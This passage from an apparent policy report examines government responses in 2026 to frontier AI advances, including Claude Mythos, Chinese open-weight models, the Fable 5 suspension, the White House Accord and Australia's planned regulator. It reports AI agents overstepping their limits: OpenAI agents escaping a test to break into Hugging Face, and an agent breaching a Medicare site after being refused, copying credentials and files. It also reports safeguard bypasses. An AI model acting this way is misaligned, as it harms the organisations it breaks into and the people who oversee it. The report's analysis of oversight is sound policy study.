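His argument resembles the case in Armstrong's racing model in which a safety minimum binds only the leader, who then loses. But that happens only if the rule delays the leader by more than its lead. If the American lead is six months and every release waits one month for tests, the lead in released models falls to five months. It does not fall by another month with each model, because the company can keep working on the next one during the tests. Blocking a model altogether would shorten the lead more. K3 is also weak evidence about how much such restrictions shorten the lead, since the government's 30-day review was voluntary and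 only six weeks old. The main exception was the government's June order to suspend access to Fable 5.

Sacks's former colleagues were making the distillation charge that same month, and it weakens his case further. A Chinese company cannot easily distill a model that an American company has not released, so to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, delaying American releases also slows Chinese companies.

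McGuire made a more careful version of the argument. He said that while China is close behind, American politicians will find it very hard to impose rules that narrow the gap, and that such rules may be unwise. He also expects China to cut corners because it thinks it can catch up. He would first cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, then use the larger lead to regulate. The November rule is a step in that direction, but it does nothing to make Congress regulate afterwards.

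Sacks's opponents could also point out that an American rule cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model. Anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, for a few thousand dollars in the case of one Zhipu model, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). On this view, open weights make it more urgent to find out what each new model can do and to fix the systems it might attack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before open models match today's frontier. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* argues for stronger defences because a government can't stop software at the border.

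In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. Around the same time, according to public reports that the committee cites, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

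These events strengthen the case for testing and hardening more than the case for approval gates on American models, because such gates would not have kept DeepSeek's model from the attacker. The Just Security article recommends that CAISI routinely test Chinese models and develop standards that cloud companies and government buyers would adopt. Restrictions would follow where the evidence supports them. The article also calls for tougher export controls, so testing and denial can be combined.

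### Mostly denial, and one new task

| Measure | Kind | Did the release cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate (January 2025) | Acceleration | No, it came before the crash |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Mostly acceleration | Trump ordered it before the crash, but some contents may be reactions to R1 |
| H20 licences (April 2025, reversed in July) | Denial | Partly, since members of Congress cited DeepSeek |
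| Bans on DeepSeek in government systems | Hardening | Yes |
| Published tests of Chinese models | Closest to hardening | Partly, and K3 sped them up |
| Distillation advisory (September 2026) | Denial, with some hardening | Partly, since the accusations began before K3 |
| Rule on rented computing power (November 2026) | Denial | Partly, since the loophole dated from 2023 |

The security agencies' advisory is a borderline case of hardening, which usually means protecting targets such as banks from hackers. The agencies tell AI companies to look for accounts that run nonstop, and suggest quietly switching suspected copiers to a weaker model. These measures protect American companies, but their aim is to keep an ability from China.

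R1 prompted talk of accelerating AI development but little new action, because Trump had already chosen that policy. After K3, the emphasis shifted towards denial. Neither release led to binding oversight of American developers, and Sacks used both to argue against it.

Congress may still act on the 12 recommendations that the Homeland Security and China committees made on 20 November 2026, which include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) dates the committees' inquiry to 29 April, eleven weeks before K3 came out, so the model did not prompt it.

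Regular testing of Chinese models is the closest thing to a lasting safety task that the two shocks produced. CAISI had published five reports on them by the summer of 2026. The testing has political support partly because the models are foreign. Officials who dislike regulating American companies can comfortably fund tests that embarrass Chinese ones. CAISI can use the same staff and methods to measure an American model's hacking ability, but a bad result for Moonshot gives it no power to delay a release by Anthropic or OpenAI.

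## How did the United States respond to Claude Mythos?

From April to December 2026, the American government responded to Claude Mythos with voluntary arrangements and one compulsory order. The order was written only to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, but it made them unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks. Mythos was a domestic shock, so officials could give orders to the company that made it, which they could not do with DeepSeek or Moonshot. They mostly chose not to, and justified that choice largely by citing foreign rivals.

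### The meeting with the banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They wanted the banks to understand the risk from Mythos and similar models and to defend their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were invited, and many were already in town for an industry meeting. At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. People familiar with the meeting said Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the financial system and was unrelated to the court case.

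Officials could move this fast because Anthropic had told them about the model's hacking abilities before the announcement. A foreign rival is unlikely to give such a warning. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If he was right, the government already had some influence over releases in April, without a law or order to back it. But Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, so it is hard to tell how much officials influenced its decision.

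### Executive Order 14409

After the administration dropped a draft order in May, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. Much of the order is about improving cyber defenses. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

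The third section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the testing scheme. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

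Each of these steps is voluntary. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a company could offer two days and still take part. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no separate waiting period before a model reaches the public.

The NSA has expert staff and can keep secrets, and publishing the tests might help developers train their models to pass them. But outsiders cannot check a classified threshold, and the NSA has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, because it breaks into foreign networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The threshold also depends entirely on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Romano complains that crisis laws tend to solve some other problem, but this order may focus too narrowly on the crisis that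 prompted it.

This section of the order ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new AI models. This limits how officials can use the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could try another route.

The order refers to "adversaries" and "global AI dominance" but does not name Mythos or China. Its timing and its focus on software flaws suggest that the testing scheme and the clearinghouse for flaws were reactions to Mythos. Trump had opposed licensing rules since his 2024 campaign, so the refusal to require licences was not a reaction to Mythos. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order Trump had revoked, but that the emphasis had moved from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against attack.

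Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction. He told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that the government also needed the power to block releases that threaten national security. According to a blog post by Goryachev, which is weak evidence, officials finished the voluntary framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by early August.

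### Faster adoption by the military

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum does call for reliable and controllable systems. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as lip service.

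NSPM-11 also gives the government leverage over developers that has little to do with safety. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Companies that want government contracts therefore have a reason to avoid displeasing the administration. This could make them more likely to accept voluntary tests, but also to allow military uses they consider unsafe. Crowell & Moring also expects the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon.

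### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released its new model in two versions on 9 June. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both versions by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export rules can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both versions for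 everyone.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the fullest legal account of the episode. The government cited a way to bypass Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company then trained a new filter that blocked the bypass. The government let access return in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

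Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to how the government had used its power. It said that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in criticising an order that shut down its product, but it was also asking for a law that would bind it permanently, which was more than the administration wanted.

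The objection about process is strong. If the directive relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, Anthropic could hardly have obtained normal judicial review, because that law exempts most of the department's decisions from it. Officials could answer that Congress had given them no better tool and that they could not wait for one while the public was using a model they thought dangerous. The directive also produced a better filter, and the gradual return of access depended on evidence that the fix worked. Perez notes that existing rules for stopping AI systems almost never specify how or when a system may restart.

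The directive also hurt people the government was trying to help. Ten days earlier, Trump had told agencies to get advanced models to those who defend important networks. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, defenders already using it lost access too.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A company that did so could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners, and the order would no longer work as a recall. The strongest measure the government took against a domestic developer was thus legally a denial of access to foreigners, and it worked as oversight only because Anthropic's records did not show which customers were foreign.

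### The delay of GPT-5.6

Later in June, OpenAI complied under protest with a government request to delay its next model, GPT-5.6. It staggered the release, and the model reached the public around 9 July, about two weeks after the Guardian reported the request. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed them in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had similar arrangements.

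OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best model with 90 minutes' notice, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. That directive probably made the later request more persuasive, though OpenAI may also have wanted to keep good relations with an important customer. Voluntary rules can work well while companies believe that refusing will lead to something worse. But their effect then depends on the attitude of a particular administration, whose requests companies cannot easily predict.

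### The White House Accord

The next round of measures responded more to accidents than to Mythos. In July, some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a hacking test onto the internet, and about 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Anthropic later reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

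Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints as their models grow more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, asks for less. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

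- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The Accord is not legally enforceable. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide how it is tested. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

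Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's comment that the Accord was only "a start" with David Sacks's statement that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

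Public promises can have some legal force even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, though probably not one that hired a lenient auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials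 to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The US task force acted before it had adopted a charter. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force's reaction as its first "action". Its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Clayton later said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which means the task force has no penalties of its own.

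The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027. The Wall Street Journal obtained the charter, and Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises its account. Industry is to remain the main manager of AI risk, and the task force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. But the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to report hacks, breaches and bypassed safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. It allows the government to extend the task force or move its work to a permanent agency. Moving the work to a permanent agency would be the most likely way for the task force to leave a lasting safety institution.

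At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton said Sacks is leading the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks has used each Chinese release to argue against new rules, which is a reason to doubt the study's independence. But Trump might take a warning from Sacks more seriously than the same warning from Anthropic.

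Michael is designing a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the government. The system could outlast everything else the task force does, because an agency could run it cheaply and it would give officials information they now get late or from newspapers. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so it seems to be aimed mostly at people who misuse AI rather than at the models' own behaviour.

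The task force had published no findings by early December. The closest thing to a finding was a White House statement of 3 December, which repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same statement gave the Accord its first deadlines. By 31 December each signatory is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, also by 31 January.

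The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have at most a month before the board met, and the standards it was supposed to check might not exist until the last day of that month. The first board reviews could therefore happen before any auditor has reported.

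### The case for voluntary rules

Clayton put the administration's argument most clearly when he told the Wall Street Journal that the "risk of not being first is high." He said coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries, including ones nobody has identified yet, and being first would help the country deal with them. Trump told executives that the United States had "a very big lead" and would keep it. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about human extinction alarmist and said the people at the labs had to accept responsibility.

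Practical arguments also support this approach. Companies know their own models better than officials do, and they can change a voluntary standard in weeks. The June directive also showed that a compulsory order can be clumsy when officials have no established procedure.

If the United States has a very big lead, it can give up some of it to allow time for testing. If the lead is small, as Kimi K3 suggested in July, delay does more harm, but Armstrong's racing model implies that voluntary promises are also least reliable in a close race. Neither a large lead nor a small one is a good reason to leave safety to the companies alone, though a small lead is a reason to keep any required tests short.

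Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, "just like there are in other industries", and has pointed to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to run, as models. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has a similar idea, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) lists an industry self-regulatory body among the options. Finance has such a body for stockbrokers, but federal law requires most brokers to join it, and the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without a statute would lack these features, which make self-regulation work in finance.

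### What a later president could drop

| Measure | Legal basis | Could a later president drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | The president's general authority | Yes, with a signature |
| NSPM-11 (5 June) | The president's general authority | Yes, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Export controls, exact basis unstated | It has already ended, but the power remains |
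| Delay of GPT-5.6 (June to July) | Voluntary agreements | It has ended, and a new administration need not ask again |
| White House Accord (29 September) | None | Yes, by ignoring it, and a company could also walk away |
| Super Intelligence Force (October) | The president's decision | Yes, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone extends it |

The export control power is probably the only one that rests on an act of Congress, and Congress did not write that act with AI safety in mind. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or was just public relations. The administration had done little to win over its own party either. Several influential Republican senators learned of the task force only when Trump announced it, according to Politico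 reporting cited in UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. Agencies are often weak when their opponents help create them, but if nobody in Congress helps create an agency, nobody there has a reason to defend it.

Members of Congress have drafted alternatives, including H.R. 6356, which would require evaluation of certain AI models before release, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July. By October, Congress had passed no law establishing who may stop a dangerous AI system. This gap is not unique to the United States. Perez surveyed forty sets of AI rules in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system.

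The new Democratic majorities take over in January, just after the Accord's first deadline. They could subpoena the auditors' reports on their own, but passing a licensing law would require Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

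## How did US allies and partners respond to Claude Mythos?

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and the US government could overrule it, but allied governments could not. They did have power over their own banks, so they started there, and most of what they did in 2026 was to make systems harder to attack. Australia also planned a regulator for AI companies, but only after an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government websites.

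### Calling in the banks

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, finance officials from around the world were in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star, describes them trying to find out how big an advance Mythos was and how much Anthropic would share with foreign officials and banks.

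Britain could act quickly because the Bank of England already ran a Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Its members include the heads of the eight largest British banks, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre (The Next Web, *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*). The group met on 22 April, 15 days after the announcement, and declared the industry "prepared" (Bloomberg Law, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). Its member banks had an obvious interest in reassuring their customers.

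Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the same day that the Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan would join a meeting on 24 April with the country's three megabanks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Katayama wanted to begin a discussion and did not expect firm conclusions. The Bank of Canada also met with Canadian financial institutions, and Indian ministries ordered stronger defences for the financial sector.

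The European Central Bank (ECB) acted later but asked for more. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the euro area's largest banks. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave the banks until 31 October to submit a plan stating what they would fix, who would do it and by when. They had to install software updates faster, watch their networks more closely and check that their technology suppliers could keep up in the short term, and replace systems that manufacturers no longer support over the longer term.

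Banks need to install software updates quickly because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Frank Elderson of the ECB told the Financial Times in May that attackers could now do this within 30 minutes, according to CryptoNewz's *‘Clock Is Ticking,’ ECB Warns Banks Over Mythos and AI Cyber Risks*.

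Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but preferred to bring banks together to compare weaknesses. "It's not about issuing edicts," he said, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Banks may well be franker in a private meeting than in a document that a supervisor will grade, but a written plan gives the supervisor something to check later. The ECB's letter carries no fines, though The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* notes that the ECB may use the plans to rank banks and press the slowest.

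### Do existing regulators absorb shocks better?

Bank supervisors responded first because they already had the legal authority, staff and contacts that a new body would have needed years to acquire. The ECB could cite the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in December 2022. It had a team assigned to each large bank and knew whom to write to. Its reach extended to the American banks closest to the shock. Pape points out in *ECB tells banks* that the euro-area subsidiaries of J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley faced the same deadline.

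An existing regulator therefore has a large advantage in hardening. It also has a legal basis and staff that do not depend on continued concern about Mythos. But extra work for supervisors displaces other work. The ECB postponed its annual survey of banks' IT risks from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it might also adjust inspections.

A supervisor's authority also doesn't guarantee that banks are secure. The ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The figure came out only three weeks after the deadline for the plans, so it is little evidence of whether the plans will work. But it suggests that earlier supervision had left many problems unfixed. Buch had told banks to deal with problems still open from past inspections and a 2024 stress test.

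The larger weakness is that bank supervisors examine the targets of an attack, not the AI model. The ECB can ask a bank how fast it installs updates, but it has no comparable way to find out what Anthropic's next model will be able to do, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it might attack a computer system during its own training. Buch wrote that the new models speed up and enlarge existing risks without creating "entirely new" ones. That describes a bank's position reasonably well, but a government that relied on it would have little reason to examine the models themselves.

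Supervisors also have trouble working across borders. The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, normally coordinates countries' responses to financial dangers. The Star reports that it has mostly stayed out of cyber risk because some members do not want to discuss their weaknesses in a group that includes China. Finance ministers from the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, discussed an international framework for AI in April but did not agree on how to create one.

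Outside banking, governments mostly offered advice. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online and to deal with outdated technology, according to Cyber Daily. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that boards accept brief outages of their online services more often, because quick repairs sometimes go wrong. The advice is sound, but nobody may check whether an organisation has followed it until something goes wrong.

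### What the June ban changed

When the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, euro-area banks lost little access. Most had never been part of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with 40 to 50 organisations, and in May Elderson was already asking American banks to share what they had learned. British institutions stood to lose more, because Anthropic had planned in April to give them access. Most other users abroad mainly lost the use of Fable 5 for 19 days.

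The political effect may have been greater, because the order covered foreigners in general, not only those from hostile countries. An allied bank or ministry that came to depend on an American model could lose it overnight. Its government could respond by doing without the model, bargaining for access, building a model at home or developing its own ability to test foreign ones. There are examples of all four, but little evidence that the ban caused them.

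Before the ban, Australia had already chosen to manage without the most advanced models. In May, its Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they did not need these models to stay protected and should fix neglected basics first, iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Going without them works well for common software, since every country gets the update if Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows. It works less well for an old system that an agency built for itself, because no outside company is searching it for flaws.

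Bargaining also began before June. At the April meetings, European officials pressed their American counterparts for information. In early September Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, went to California to discuss working with OpenAI and other companies on their newest models. Such deals can help, but the US government showed in June that it could override a company's promise to a foreign customer.

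Building models and data centres at home costs more. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, an aggregator's summary and therefore weak evidence, reports that South Korea and India are developing their own advanced models, and that Australia wants the leading companies to run their models in Australian data centres to keep access during a diplomatic rupture. But local data centres would not have preserved access in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. An Australian-owned model would have stayed available, but it would protect Australians less if attackers had a better one.

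Testing a model costs less than building one, and Britain was well placed to do it because UK AISI had evaluated Mythos Preview in April. Australia had its own AI Safety Institute, and in July it created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards. The office's task was to set domestic rules for AI rather than to secure access, so despite the timing it does not appear to have been a response to the ban. In September experts were still calling for more money and staff for both bodies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

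### The Medicare breach

Australia had already suffered a different sort of shock on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was training the model to do research with published figures and had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions.

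When the website refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way into the non-public part of the system. It ran commands there, copied internal files and login credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

Marles said that the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". But OpenAI reported a few days later that its agents had found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. They had also tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

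Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* supplies most of the dates for what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics website |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face incident |
| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the company has formally notified the government |
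| 10 September | OpenAI sends an email to a public Medicare mailbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the website, informs the national cybersecurity centre |
| 24 September | The government orders a rapid review |
| 10 November | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces plans for a regulator |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and nearly four more to report it. Australia requires companies that suffer an intrusion to disclose it within 72 hours. A similar rule for AI developers, with the deadline counted from discovery, would have removed most of the reporting delay, but OpenAI would not have noticed the breach any sooner.

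Services Australia had not raised the alarm either. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* describes an earlier audit that found the agency poorly prepared to keep operating after a major breach. The website was also an outdated system of the kind Home Affairs had warned about in May. The minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, probably the most immediate fix to come out of the affair.

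### Australia plans a regulator

The Medicare breach led Australia to a more ambitious plan than Mythos had, even though Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans for a new AI safety regulator in November. The regulator could penalise companies that fail to secure their models, refuse independent checks or do not report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review but did not publish the full report.

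Some of the recommendations the Australian government accepted commit it only to considering a new law. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" it. Another recommendation is to consider a crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Mandatory reporting is more likely to become law, because ministers separately promised to put it in their AI bill. OpenAI and Anthropic also told Parliament in October that they would welcome such a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

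TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027, so not all of this was a reaction to the breach. The regulator and the possible new crime are more likely to be reactions, since ministers announced them afterwards and cited OpenAI's conduct to justify them. This fits the pattern in which visible harm makes new oversight possible, although here a small harm was enough. Australians could see that a named company had broken into a named website and then kept quiet about it for weeks, whereas with Mythos they had received only a warning.

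The plan is not yet law, and its timetable has slipped. In September an assistant minister expected to introduce the bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. By November the government was promising only to introduce it in 2027. A bill that creates a regulator takes longer to draft, which may explain the delay, but the delay also gives public anger more time to fade.

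The Australian government had not set the size of the penalties, and the Australian Computer Society asked where it would find qualified people to test the models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force. That may be useful, but a regulator needs funding that does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

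It is also unclear how much an Australian regulator could see. A test before public release would have missed the model that broke into the Medicare website, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The planned standards cover every stage of development, but they apply to companies that want to operate in Australia. Canberra has some leverage over OpenAI, which wants to operate there and has a stake in a large data centre project that still needs government clearance. A foreign developer with no Australian business would have much less to lose if its agent broke into the same website.

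The US government may object too. The Trump administration has already denounced Australia's planned online safety rules as "censorship", and the companies a regulator would supervise most closely are American. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher quoted by TimesLIVE, thinks Australian ministers either do not expect a backlash or have decided that public concern at home outweighs it.

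## How has China responded to American advances?

Unlike US allies, China could not ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, because Anthropic does not offer its models there. Over the previous forty years, the Chinese government had usually responded to foreign advances by funding programmes to catch up. After Mythos, it concentrated instead on controlling which Chinese technology leaves the country. By December 2026, China still had no body with both the skill to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and the power to stop its release.

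### The 863 Programme

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists from China's weapons and satellite programmes wrote to the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping. They argued that the American plan would advance many other technologies and that China had to keep up. Two days later Deng told officials to act on the letter without delay. The resulting programme was called the 863 Programme, after the year and month of the letter.

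China's 863 Program had a budget of about 10 billion yuan over 15 years and covered seven fields, including computing, lasers and biotechnology. Most of the work was civilian. The scientists who proposed the program also had their own reasons to want it, since Deng was cutting military spending.

Like Japan's Fifth Generation, the Strategic Defense Initiative was an announcement, so it was not strictly a capability shock. The United States never built the shield, but China lost little because it had mostly chosen to follow the related research. The Chinese programme's computing experts considered imitating the Fifth Generation's reasoning machines but settled on parallel computers, and the supercomputer maker Sugon grew out of that work. The programme ran for thirty years before the government merged it into a broader research fund in 2016.

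### Did AlphaGo cause the 2017 plan?

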